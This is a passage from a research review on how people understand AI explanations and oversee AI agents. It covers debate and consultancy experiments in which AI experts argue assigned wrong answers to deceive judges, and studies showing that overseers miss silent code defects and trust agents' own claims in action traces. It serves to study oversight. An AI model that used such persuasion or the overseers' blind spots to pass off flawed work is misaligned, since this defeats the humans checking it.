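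Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational Explanations*, found a clear benefit from conversation. Their 60 participants saw explanations of image-recognition models. Most of these explanations highlighted the parts of a picture that had influenced the model. To test understanding, the researchers showed participants pictures that three models had labelled identically, along with each model's explanation, and asked which model would be most accurate on new pictures. They chose pictures where the better models had relied on more sensible features, so a person who understood the explanations could tell the models apart.

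After a first test, 20 people spent 15 minutes rereading the explanations. Another 20 discussed them with LLaVA-1.5, a publicly available model that handles pictures and text. The last 20 talked to a version that Zhang and colleagues had trained further on artificial conversations about explanations, after filtering out replies that seemed false. Everyone then took the test again. The table averages the results across the study's four explanation methods.

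| Activity | Right model chosen, before and after | Felt understanding out of 7, before and after | Trust out of 7, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rereading | 45% → 47% | 4.15 → 4.10 | 4.05 → 4.08 |
| Ordinary LLaVA-1.5 | 46% → 54% | 3.90 → 4.70 | 4.14 → 4.44 |
| Further-trained version | 46% → 67% | 3.90 → 5.20 | 4.10 → 4.98 |

Time alone can't explain the gain, since the rereading group spent about as long on the explanations and barely improved. The quality of the answers seems to have affected test scores more than felt understanding. The ordinary model raised felt understanding by more than half as much as the further-trained model did, but test scores by well under half as much. When annotators checked 30 answers from each model, they rated about 72% of the ordinary model's answers as factually correct and about 83% of the further-trained model's. With groups of 20, this comparison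 is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that talking about an explanation reassures people even when some of the answers are wrong.

The rereading group had as much time as the people who could ask questions, but less information. Of the 358 questions asked, 87 were about basic concepts, such as what a deep learning model is. The rereading group could not look these up, so a glossary might have produced part of the same gain. In the loan and bicycle experiments, where the researchers gave both groups largely the same information, conversation did not clearly improve tested understanding. The three experiments differ in many other ways, but together they suggest that conversation helps mainly when it adds information the written explanation left out.

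### Explainers that check and adapt

A system that only answers questions still depends on readers to notice gaps in their own understanding. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could help find those gaps. Their 277 participants spent up to 15 minutes talking to Llama 3.1, an openly available model, about the board game Quarto, the formation of black holes or the stages of sleep. For about half of them, the model was instructed only to act as an explainer. For the rest, it was also instructed to ask questions to find gaps in the person's knowledge, and to adjust its explanations to what it found.

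People who used the model with the longer instructions rated it 4.1 out of 5 for checking and adapting, compared with 3.7 in the other group, and sent it slightly more messages (9.3 compared with 8.2). But they didn't learn more. They answered 74.6% of the comprehension questions correctly, compared with 75.1% in the other group. On questions about applying what they had learned, they scored 69.5%, compared with 67.0%, which was not a significant difference. People's ratings of how well they understood rose by 1.3 points out of 5 in both groups.

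The model adapted too inconsistently for this result to show that adapting to a listener is useless. Fichtel and colleagues looked at 14 conversations in which the person had signalled confusion, and measured how hard the model's explanations were to read before and after. The text became about 15% simpler for sleep and 14% simpler for black holes, but 38% more complex for Quarto. Even when instructed to draw people into the conversation, the model averaged 12 sentences per reply. Turns that long give an explainer rather little information about what the listener has understood.

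Average scores were almost the same with and without the adaptive instructions. But more people did very well with them and more did very badly, which Fichtel and colleagues take as a hopeful sign that the approach might have helped some people. If it did, it must have harmed others by about as much. The standard deviation was also only slightly larger, at 16.6 points compared with 15.6, so the difference in spread may not reflect a real effect.

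Among people who talked to the adaptive version, those who offered more explanations of their own scored slightly higher on the comprehension test (a rank correlation of 0.16). Explaining may have improved their understanding, which would support explain-back, a method that asks listeners to restate an explanation so that the explainer can correct it. Or they may have explained more because they already understood the topic. Fichtel and colleagues can't tell which, because they tested comprehension only after the conversation to avoid giving the questions away.

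### Explainers who argue for a wrong answer

The explainer in all of these experiments was supposed to be accurate, but an overseer must also cope with one that is wrong and persuasive. Researchers in scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that know more than they do, test this by telling experts which answer to defend. In *consultancy*, one expert argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time, and a judge can question the expert before choosing an answer. In *debate*, two experts argue for opposing answers in front of the judge.

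Consultancy resembles the manager's chat with her agent, except that the manager normally has some reason to expect her agent to be right. Consultancy therefore tests whether asking questions protects a listener from a false account. Debate adds a second expert who has a motive to show that the first is wrong.

In an early experiment, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people as the experts, most of them from New York University's debating team. The judges answered a question about a science-fiction story they hadn't read. The experts had the story and could show the judge short quotations, which the software verified as genuine. Judges could ask for as many rounds as they liked, but more rounds slightly lowered their score.

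Dishonest consultants deceived the judges 40% of the time. Judges reached the right answer in 74% of consultancies overall, compared with 84% of debates, even though consultancies averaged 4.0 rounds and debates only 2.7. In 52% of the consultancies where the judge answered wrongly, the judge had failed to get the key evidence from a dishonest consultant. Since the judges hadn't read the story, they often couldn't know what to ask for. The manager had the same difficulty with weekends, although her agent wasn't trying to hide anything.

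GPT-4 was much worse than the debaters at deceiving judges. Judges were right 87% of the time when it defended a wrong answer, but only 74% when it defended the right one. Michael and colleagues suggest that catching the model in a clumsy lie revealed the right answer. GPT-4 is a 2023 model, and current ones may lie more convincingly.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used similar stories with AI experts and human judges to compare fixed and interactive debates. Judges read a finished transcript in the fixed debates, and could comment or ask questions after each round in the interactive ones. They were equally accurate in both. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, because questions should let judges steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about.

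A likely explanation is that the opposing debater had already asked the hard questions. The opponent had read the story and knew where the other side's argument was weak, while the judge had to guess. If so, a judge's questions add little to those of a well-informed critic, but they might still add a lot to a single explanation that nobody has challenged.

The fixed version of consultancy in this study doesn't test one-shot explanation, because no group read an unchallenged argument. GPT-4-Turbo questioned the consultant, and the human judge then read the whole exchange without taking part in it. Debate beat consultancy in both the fixed and interactive versions, and human judges' overall accuracy was 88% with debate and 78% with consultancy.

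Stories have the advantage that judges start with no opinion about them. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, instead recruited 68 people with strong views about COVID-19, half mainstream and half sceptical, to judge factual claims about the disease. The judges answered before and after three rounds with either two GPT-4o debaters or one GPT-4o consultant, and could ask questions in both setups. Debate raised their accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%. Consultancy left it almost unchanged, at 61.4% before and 60.0% after.

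That small change in the average conceals two large ones. The counts that Rahman and colleagues give for each kind of session make it possible to separate them:

| Consultant argued for | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right answer | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| The wrong answer | 230 | 61% | 37% |

People shifted strongly towards the consultant's answer, and being able to ask questions did not stop them from following a wrong one. They were more likely to change their answer when the consultant was right. People who started with the wrong answer switched 75% of the time when a consultant argued for the right one, while people who started with the right answer gave it up 51% of the time when a consultant argued against it. That difference is useful, but an overseer who abandons half of her correct judgments after a short chat does not provide much of a check.

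Consultancy, in which people talked to a single consultant, also left them with unreliable confidence. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared gap between how sure people said they were and whether they were right, so lower is better. Debate scored 0.231. Consultancy scored 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by answering "50%" every time.

These results suggest that a critic is more valuable than a conversation. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) examined which part of a debate helps the judge. Their judges were AI models, so the results are only a hint about people. One model solved a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle and defended its solution. It chose the answer itself, so nobody forced it to defend a false one. A critic then agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged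 whether the solution was correct. Unlike the judges in the story experiments, this judge could see the whole problem.

Adding a critic significantly improved the judge's verdicts in three of the five combinations of models. Nearly all of the improvement came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference. In a preliminary test, letting the judge ask questions had no significant effect on accuracy either.

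In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. The judges also tended to summarise what the critic had written instead of checking it. One judge had worked through the problem itself in 67–82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one. A busy manager could easily do the same if a second agent reviewed the first agent's work for her.

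For the clinic, an independent critique that the manager reads once might catch a bug in the code more reliably than a long chat with the agent that wrote it. But it probably wouldn't correct her idea of what "24 hours" means. The critic checks the agent's answer against the problem, and the code does exactly what the message says, so somebody has to find out what she thinks to discover her misunderstanding.

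### Where interaction improved understanding

The table lists the comparisons. Michael et al. and Rahman et al. let judges ask questions in every condition, so their results show the effect of adding an opponent rather than of interaction.

| Study | Comparison | Measure | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Interactive displays or plain text | Locating a faulty step | 79–85% against 66% |
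| He and colleagues | Chatbots with buttons or dashboard | Felt and tested understanding | No significant difference |
| He and colleagues | GPT-4 assistant or dashboard | Tested understanding; keeping a correct answer | Lower; 11% against 29% |
| Kruschel and colleagues | Chat or written answers | Questions about the model, with help removed | 50% against 47%, not significant |
| Zhang and colleagues | Chat with the further-trained model or rereading | Choosing the best model; felt understanding | Up 21 points against 2; up 1.3 against no gain |
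| Fichtel and colleagues | Adaptive or ordinary chat | Comprehension test; felt understanding | 74.6% against 75.1%; up 1.3 in both |
| Khan and colleagues | Interactive or fixed debate | Choosing the right answer | No difference |
| Michael and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, human experts | Choosing the right answer | 84% against 74% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Debate or consultancy, AI experts | Choosing the right answer | 70% against 60% |
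| Elasky and colleagues | Debate with or without rebuttals, AI judges | Judging a solution | No measurable difference |

Only one of these experiments shows a conversation improving tested understanding over a one-shot explanation, and its comparison group had less information. The displays improved a narrower skill, finding errors in arithmetic. These results support interaction much less strongly than the Lego experiment with pairs of people did.

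Part of the reason may be that the Lego builders replied constantly and the director had to deal with each reply before going on. People in the AI experiments asked a few questions or pressed buttons, and the system rarely checked how they had understood the answers. The Lego instructions were also improvised, while several of the written explanations in the AI experiments were carefully designed. It is too early to conclude that grounding matters less with an AI, because most of these systems did so little of it.

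The results also don't fit the idea that conversation creates only a feeling of understanding. In the loan experiment, the chatbots didn't significantly raise felt understanding over the dashboard, and the GPT-4 assistant's clearest effect was on reliance. The ordinary LLaVA-1.5 model comes closest to that idea, since it reassured people more than it taught them. In Fichtel and colleagues' experiment, the adaptive instructions improved people's opinion of the explainer but didn't change their felt or tested understanding. An organisation that asked its staff which system adapted to them best, and chose on that basis, would have picked one that taught them no more than the alternative.

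### What the experiments have not separated

A conversation gives a person extra information and lets her choose what it is about. To separate these effects, researchers could let one person question an AI, then give the transcript to a second person who has seen the same explanation. Both would get the same words, but only the first would have chosen the questions. Schober and Clark's experiment with overhearers made this comparison for spoken instructions. Khan and colleagues came close with their fixed consultancies, but an AI model asked the questions and the outcome was a choice between two answers.

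Nobody has cleanly compared an explainer that checks understanding with a one-shot explanation. Fichtel and colleagues compared two kinds of chat, but their model often failed to follow the instructions that distinguished them. A better experiment would ensure that the system checks understanding, for example by making it ask every person to apply the explanation to a case and move on only after it has corrected any mistakes. The researchers could also let one group ask questions, to see whether the system's questions or the person's helped more.

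Researchers would also need to choose cases where the explainer could not have known what the listener took for granted, because grounding theory predicts that interaction helps most there. None of these experiments set out to create that situation. Researchers could do so by briefing some participants in a way that makes the wrong reading natural. For example, half of them might learn that the clinic counts all its notice periods in working days, and then read a message about a 24-hour limit.

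Most of the explainers in these experiments also explained something other than their own reasoning. The chatbots for loans, bicycles and pictures explained the output of a separate prediction model, and Llama 3.1 explained textbook topics. Consultants and debaters argued for answers assigned to them. Elasky and colleagues' models defended their own solutions, but to other models. So none of the experiments tested whether people can learn an AI's own reasons by questioning it.

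Finally, these studies tested only the human. Common ground also requires the AI to know what the human has understood, and none of the studies measured whether it did. Researchers could fairly easily test this by asking the AI, before and after the conversation, to predict which questions the person will get wrong, and comparing its predictions with the person's answers. If the predictions were no better after the conversation, the AI would have learned nothing useful about what the person still misunderstood, even if the person had learned a good deal from the AI.

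## Studies of people overseeing AI agents

People who oversee AI agents usually judge finished work, which they can often test as well as read about. Most of the overseers researchers have observed are programmers or other technology workers. They can check much more of an agent's work than the clinic manager can, so she would probably miss whatever they miss.

### Code that passed its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people who could program in Python six small features to build, such as a function that adds up a member's charges. An AI agent wrote the code directly into the file. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. The code had to pass automatic checks before they could submit it, and the instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functions.

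The researchers controlled what the agent wrote. In each of two rounds, one piece of code was correct, one visibly failed the checks, and one had a silent defect, meaning it passed the checks but broke a requirement. In the task about charges, for example, the code ignored refunds when it should have subtracted them. Rerunning the supplied example might not expose this, but entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the total should be zero.

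Participants resolved 10 of 36 silent defects (27.8%) in the first round. After seeing how their solutions had actually performed, they resolved 18 of 35 (51.4%) in the second. These rates are weak evidence of how often reviewers miss defects in general, since success ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on the refunds task. It is more worrying that participants were usually confident when they failed. In 34 of the 43 failures (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They were hardly more confident when they succeeded, and seeing their first-round results barely changed their average confidence on these tasks (4.17 before, 4.09 after).

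Dissanayake and colleagues use these results to separate three things that "oversight" can mean:

- **Perceived oversight** is how carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the work. The researchers measured it with ratings of confidence and thoroughness.
- **Behavioural oversight** is what people visibly do to check the work, such as reading the code, running tests or questioning the agent.
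- **Effective oversight** is whether they found and fixed the defect.

A company that records how often its staff open the code before approving it is measuring behavioural oversight. In the experiment, there was plenty of that even when people failed. The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What the participant did | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| Added only general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
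| Tested a specific risk, but the wrong one | 5 |
| Produced a result that exposed the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |

In 37 of the 43 cases, participants did more than the software required. Some asked the agent to check its own code without saying what to look for. This looks diligent in a log, but it leaves the agent to decide what could be wrong.

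Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra five minutes probably came after the discovery, when participants had to diagnose the defect, fix it and test the code again, so the difference doesn't show that they should have slowed down when they missed it. Participants also weren't more successful on tasks they spent longer on. They spent 6.1 minutes on the refund task, where nine of twelve succeeded, and 8.7 minutes on the hardest one, where only one of twelve did. In the hardest task, the code was supposed to merge overlapping classes in the same room, but it also merged classes that ran back to back. Like the clinic manager's mistake, this one shows up only in boundary cases.

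Ratings of thoroughness were somewhat more informative than confidence. Among the 16 people who resolved one silent defect but not the other, the average rating was 0.93 points higher for the defect they resolved. However, they gave these ratings afterwards, and catching a defect would make most people feel thorough.

A visible failure may also make people more alert for a while. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from just six people, and participants who had not yet seen a visible failure in that round resolved 39%. It is hard to see why people would do so much worse after a warning and a success than with no warning, so chance probably explains much of the gap.

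### Reviewing a record of actions

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of how people use an AI agent's action trace, a list of its steps with explanations and screenshots. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. The agent was Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that operates a web browser.

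In the first study, participants ran several tasks at once. One was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six of them, the agent couldn't find the child price and estimated it. Three participants noticed the estimate, but none of them reached the right figure. The request didn't say where they lived, and only two participants noticed that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state, which affects the price.

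The second study compared three ways of summarising a trace. A flowchart showed the agent's main steps, a short text linked each claim to a screenshot, and a specification listed what the task required and what the agent had assumed. Participants correctly judged 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the specification. Each figure comes from only 23 judgments. Each design also had its own set of questions, so the flowchart's questions may have been harder.

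The reasons people gave for their mistakes are more useful than the ranking. Those who accepted a wrong answer often wrote that the agent's process looked reasonable. They may well have understood the plan and been right that it was good. But the agent had made an error in carrying out a particular step, and a summary of the plan leaves out how each step was done. An overseer can therefore share an agent's reasoning about the plan and be more inclined to approve bad work because of it.

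For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface around the specification. It marked each requirement as met, unknown or contradicted, and linked each one to the relevant part of the trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with this interface and four with the original trace. Half of the answers were wrong. The numbers of wrong answers caught are calculated from the averages in the paper, which doesn't state them directly.

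| | Original trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Average time to catch a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgments out of 48, because people rejected two fewer right answers. They caught the same number of wrong answers as before, but faster. With the original trace, people were noticeably less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one, so a second reviewer could have started with the cases they doubted. That difference disappeared with the new interface. The samples are small, and the confidence interval for the time saving includes zero, while the one for the rise in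 confidence only just excludes it.

The marks themselves may have caused the problem, as Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect. The researchers prepared them by hand and marked a requirement as met whenever the agent claimed in its trace to have met it. If the agent was wrong, the interface still showed a green tick beside the requirement. Marks based on an independent check of the work might have a different effect, but the researchers didn't test any.

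### What developers say they do

In these experiments the researchers knew where the errors were, so they could tell that people had missed them. The drawback was that the tasks were short and had little at stake. Interviews cover real projects, but they depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers in the summer of 2025, 12 of them from a single technology company. The developers described work at four stages: setting limits on the agent beforehand, planning the task with it, watching it run and reviewing the result. They rarely watched the agent run, perhaps because they gave it fairly small tasks that finished quickly.

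Planning is the closest of these to grounding, and Dhanorkar and colleagues describe its purpose as establishing common ground. Developers asked the agent for a plan, challenged parts of it and sometimes wrote a piece of code to show what they meant. One developer had learned from bad experience not to leave an agent entirely to itself, because it would make an important technical decision, then forget it hours later and make a different one.

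When the developers reviewed finished work, they relied on four shortcuts. They treated the agreed plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, took passing tests as proof of correct code, skimmed for anything odd, and trusted the agent in areas they didn't know. A plan that both parties have discussed may be common ground about what the agent is going to do, but it isn't evidence of what it did. Relying on passing tests would have missed every silent defect in the programming experiment. Trusting the agent in unfamiliar areas puts the most trust in it where the developer is least able to judge it. One participant had shipped a feature in a programming language that was new to them a month earlier, after reading every line and finding that they "looked legit".

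How closely developers reviewed code also depended on its purpose. One developer read and approved every line because colleagues would make decisions that relied on knowing exactly how the code worked. Another let agents run freely on prototypes that only had to work in a demonstration. Both applied the grounding criterion sensibly, since a prototype requires less understanding than code that colleagues depend on.

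Developers who review an agent's code carefully can still approve its actions without a close look. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without a close look. These actions include running commands and reading files, and a command can delete data without leaving any sign in the code. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents approved actions this way more often than those who didn't, perhaps because heavy users both hear of more incidents and face more requests. The survey can't confirm that explanation, and its respondents were volunteers describing their own habits.

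People can also be wrong about what they find easy to understand. Developers in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) generally reported understanding generated code less well than code they had written themselves. One said that human-written code was usually easier to follow and gave some unfamiliar code from the experiment as an example, but a model had written that code too.

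### Understanding at the expense of finished work

Watching people work avoids relying on their memory, but *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) points out that a screen recording may show that a developer ran a test without showing what they understood afterwards. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) addressed this by having 20 professionals think aloud as they worked with a coding agent, then asking them about what they had built.

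Participants had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. The instructions said that the data didn't record who had left, so participants had to invent a substitute. Without intervention, the agent would typically use columns such as working hours to label employees as likely to leave, then train a model to predict that label from the same columns. Such a model can appear more than 90% accurate even though it doesn't help predict who actually leaves. Of the 15 participants who submitted a working model, 11 submitted one with this flaw, and none of the 11 noticed it.

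Ma and colleagues classified seven of the sessions as ending in human understanding. In all seven, the participant had reviewed the agent's work by asking it questions or by giving it critical guidance, which meant challenging its method and telling it what to change. Three other participants asked questions but did not reach understanding, and neither did any of the nine who reviewed the work only superficially.

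The seven who gained understanding completed less of the required work, averaging 23%, compared with 74% in the sessions that the researchers classified as ending in task completion. Two other designers handed in complete notebooks but scored zero on questions about their contents. One of them had sent the agent only two messages: the task itself and a question about whether the result met all the requirements.

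This doesn't prove that questioning an agent produces understanding. Five of the seven were relatively expert in data science, including all four who gave critical guidance, and experts would ask better questions and understand more anyway. The same researchers also judged both how people had reviewed the work and how the session had ended, so the two classifications aren't fully independent. One of the seven, a designer, spent the session asking conceptual questions, finished nothing, and couldn't recall the specifics afterwards.

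The reduction in completed work is better supported, because it also appears when the researchers divide people by their answers to the questions. The seven who scored highest had completed 30% of the work, and the other eleven had completed 76%. The size of the reduction must depend partly on the time limit, though. The company that devised the task as a hiring test gave applicants several days, and with that much time, the people who stopped to understand might have caught up.

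Reading the agent's output more closely did not make up for failing to question it. Two participants tried to read most of what the agent wrote, and one of them said she didn't understand it and couldn't pick out problems but would keep reading. The researchers rated both participants' work poorly for validity. In a later exercise without AI, all 20 participants reviewed a flawed analysis. More than half caught most of the errors that were plain from the text, but nobody objected to an explanation of what a negative correlation would mean, even though the reported correlations were practically zero.

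A randomised experiment gives firmer evidence that handing work to an agent reduces understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some had an agent that edited their code, showed them each change and summarised its work. The others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets, so they had to write most of the code themselves. The agent's users built better games in less time, but scored much lower on questions about their own code, by more than 0.8 standard deviations.

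The agent's summaries clearly didn't make up for the students not writing the code themselves. It is unknown whether the summaries helped at all, because no group used the agent without them. Students who pasted in the task and accepted edits automatically tended to understand least, but they may also have been the least interested. Nobody had told the students that they would be asked questions.

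### Too little effort or too little understanding

A student who only wants a working game has little reason to learn how the code centres the page, so a low score in that experiment isn't necessarily a failure by the grounding criterion. The low score becomes a failure when the purpose changes and the student has to repair the game or take responsibility for it.

The silent defects are harder to excuse in this way, because the aim was to meet every requirement. In 6 of the 43 failures, participants did nothing beyond the compulsory checks, which looks like a lack of effort. In another 14, they tested a specific risk but chose the wrong one, misread the result or couldn't make the repair. More checking of the same kind wouldn't have helped them, because they needed a better grasp of the requirements or the code. In the remaining 23, participants made only general checks, such as rerunning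 the supplied example. They may have been saving effort, or they may not have known what else to try. Participants gave both explanations. One said the tasks had felt low-stakes, and another had accepted code without understanding all of it because the output looked right.

Skill seems to matter. The seven advanced programmers resolved 57% of silent defects and the six beginners resolved 17%, though these groups are small. How often people used AI agents made no clear difference. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that extended use of AI wears away the abilities an overseer needs. The result is only weak evidence against that argument, because a single session with 36 people provides little evidence about a slow decline.

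The improvement between rounds seems to reflect effort, or at least where people directed it. Participants went beyond the compulsory checks in about 92% of cases in both rounds, but the quality of their checks improved. They tested a specific risk in 50% of cases in the first round and 63% in the second, and recognised the defect in 31% and then 54%. Nobody had taught them any more Python between rounds. One participant said that failing a task they thought they had done well made them suspect a trap. Practice with the software may also have helped, but many participants were evidently able to find defects once they had a reason to look. Researchers could test this by paying some participants for each defect they find. Any defects the paid group still missed would more likely reflect a lack of understanding.

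Most participants gave high ratings when asked whether the code met all the requirements. They seem to have accepted weak evidence, such as a passing check or a familiar example that still worked, as enough for a demanding standard. If they had knowingly settled for a quick look, as the principle of least collaborative effort might suggest, they should have given low ratings. Telling overseers that the stakes are high might make them work harder, but it wouldn't show them which evidence is weak.

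When two people talk, either can insist on stronger evidence from the other, but the agents in these studies mostly let the person decide when a review was finished. A coding agent could instead ask what the total should be for a member with a $50 charge and a $50 refund, then compare the answer with its code's output. Answering would take the programmer a few seconds and expose the defect. However, the agent may not choose the right question, because if it forgot about refunds when it wrote the code, it may well forget to ask about them.

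## What conversation logs and benchmarks show about AI systems

An AI agent that does its share of grounding would ask what people mean, check what they have understood and remember what they agreed on. In 2023, researchers began to measure part of this by counting three acts in models' text: acknowledgements (such as "I see"), clarifications (asking what the other person meant) and follow-up questions (asking for more about something already understood).

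*Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* used 300 conversations between people from emotional support chats, English lessons and attempts to persuade someone to donate to charity. For each message from the supporter, teacher or persuader, GPT-3.5 wrote its own reply based on the conversation up to that point. Its replies were on average 77.5% less likely to contain one of the three acts. In the support chats, people asked for clarification in 3% of their messages and GPT-3.5 never did.

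The counting method probably explains part of that gap, because a message counted as an acknowledgement only if it did nothing else, and chatbots seldom send just "I see". Follow-up questions allow a fairer comparison. In the support chats, GPT-3.5 asked far fewer than people did (11% of messages against 28%), but it asked about as many in the English lessons.

According to the paper's abstract, preference training, which pushes a model towards answers that raters prefer, reduces grounding acts. The paper's figures for one pair of models are more mixed. After preference training, a version of the openly available model Mistral asked fewer follow-up questions in the support chats (16% of replies, down from 20%) but acknowledged more often (19%, up from 12%), so its total grounding acts rose slightly. The acts also matched less closely the places where people used them, though the margins of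 error are wide.

Those models are now outdated. Later ones ask for clarification more often, but the rate hasn't risen steadily. In *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026) gave three OpenAI models instructions from people about which of 24 puzzle pieces to place. GPT-4.1 asked for clarification on 3.5% of the instructions, GPT-5 on 16.7% and the later GPT-5.5 on only 6.2%. GPT-5.5 had reason to ask more often, since it chose the wrong piece about a third of the time when it placed one.

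### Who repairs misunderstandings

In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) compared real users' conversations with AI systems to conversations in which a person played the assistant. The AI conversations came from Microsoft's Bing Chat and from WildChat, a collection of chats that people agreed to share in return for free access to OpenAI's models.

They sorted grounding acts into three groups. *Advancing* acts, such as follow-ups and acknowledgements, treat the conversation so far as understood. *Disambiguating* acts deal with a possible misunderstanding through either a clarification or an overresponse, which supplies more than the person asked for in case they need it. *Addressing* acts respond to a misunderstanding that is already apparent. For example, a user may correct the assistant (a repair), reword the request (a reformulation), or leave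 and start again with the same request (a restart).

| Act | Share of turns with an AI assistant | Share of turns with a human assistant |
|---|---|---|
| User repairs | 18% | 3% |
| User reformulates | 5% | 4% |
| User clarifies | 6% | 3% |
| Assistant clarifies | 2% | 2% |
| Assistant overresponds | 45% | 5% |

Shaikh and colleagues report that language models were a third as likely to clarify as humans, meaning the models' own users. People who played the assistant clarified just as rarely as the AI did. But users corrected the AI assistants six times as often as the human ones, so clarification was needed more often with the AI. The comparison between AI and human assistants is rough, because the human assistants were handling different tasks.

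Users also asked 15.6 times as many follow-up questions as the AI assistants did, compared with 1.7 times as many when the assistant was human. The AI produced too many acknowledgements, whereas in the earlier study it produced too few. Unlike the earlier count, this one included openings such as "I can help you write a story", which a model can put in front of any answer. Shaikh and colleagues warn that such openings give a false sense of understanding.

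Misunderstandings early in a conversation tended to be followed by more. In WildChat, the chance that a user's message signalled a misunderstanding was 12% at the start, but 30% if their previous message had also signalled one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 8% to 32%. The first misunderstanding may not have caused the second, because a difficult request or a demanding user could produce both. Either way, a user's first correction is a good time for the assistant to stop and ask for clarification.

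Shaikh and colleagues built a benchmark called RIFTS from 1,740 opening requests in WildChat to test whether models ask questions when they should. Models of the time, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, responded appropriately to about 2% of the requests that called for a question. That score is very low, but some of the labels are debatable because they depend on how one user continued after one reply from an older model. For example, "What causes tailbone pain?" is labeled as needing clarification, although many people would be happy with a list of causes.

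### Judging by what the partners do

The benchmark from Poelitz and colleagues uses a puzzle to measure common ground through coordinated action. One partner, the Helper, sees a target pattern of four pieces. The other, the Worker, can't see the target and has 24 pieces, some of them very alike. They have to agree by chat which pieces go where. After a practice round, they do four more puzzles that reuse the same pieces in new patterns. In similar experiments, human pairs settled on short names for the pieces and needed fewer words each time.

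Forty people each played with GPT-4.1, half as Helper and half as Worker. In half of the pairs in each group, the Helper also received snapshots of the Worker's board. Poelitz and colleagues recorded whether the finished pattern matched the target exactly, how much each partner wrote, what they called the pieces, and how often they presented, queried, repaired or accepted a description.

Pairs made up of a person and GPT-4.1 solved significantly more puzzles when the Helper could see the board, but they didn't improve with practice in either condition. Human pairs who lose a shared view usually talk more to make up for it. Without the view, these pairs asked fewer questions and corrected fewer misunderstandings than they did with it, and mostly accepted what the other had written. When one person asked GPT-4.1 "is that right?", it answered that it couldn't see their progress and went on to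 the next piece. Another person told it to rotate a piece, then had to give the same correction in the next puzzle. People adapted more than GPT-4.1 did. Some adopted the ID numbers it used for the pieces, while it kept repeating its long descriptions.

If Poelitz and colleagues had counted only grounding phrases, the pairs without a shared view would have seemed to communicate well, because their chats were full of acceptances and contained few signs of trouble. When GPT-4.1 was the Helper, it even used fewer words from puzzle to puzzle. That normally suggests growing common ground, but here it seems to have happened because GPT-4.1 didn't engage with requests for clarification. The problem became visible in the number of puzzles solved. The study had only ten people in each combination of role and view, and no human pairs did the same puzzles, so it is better evidence for checking grounding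 phrases against task success than for the size of the gap between people and AI.

The *Referential Uncertainty* study then tested whether different messages from the Worker, GPT-4.1, would have helped. It showed 210 people recorded chats from the Helper's side and asked how they would respond to the Worker's latest move. Only about 36% of these moves were right. GPT-4.1's original messages were often vague and sometimes repeated the Helper's description. Some groups saw an added description of the piece GPT-4.1 had actually placed, and some of those groups also saw hedges (expressions of doubt).

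| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message with exact description | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| The same, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
| The same, with hedges where the model reported doubt | 60.1% | 50.2% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 64.8% | 30.1% |

With the original messages, people couldn't tell right moves from wrong ones at all. Repeating the Helper's words helped little, because "I've placed the pink spiral" fits any pink spiral on the board. The exact description is the most practical improvement in the table, because the AI can provide it without knowing that it has made a mistake.

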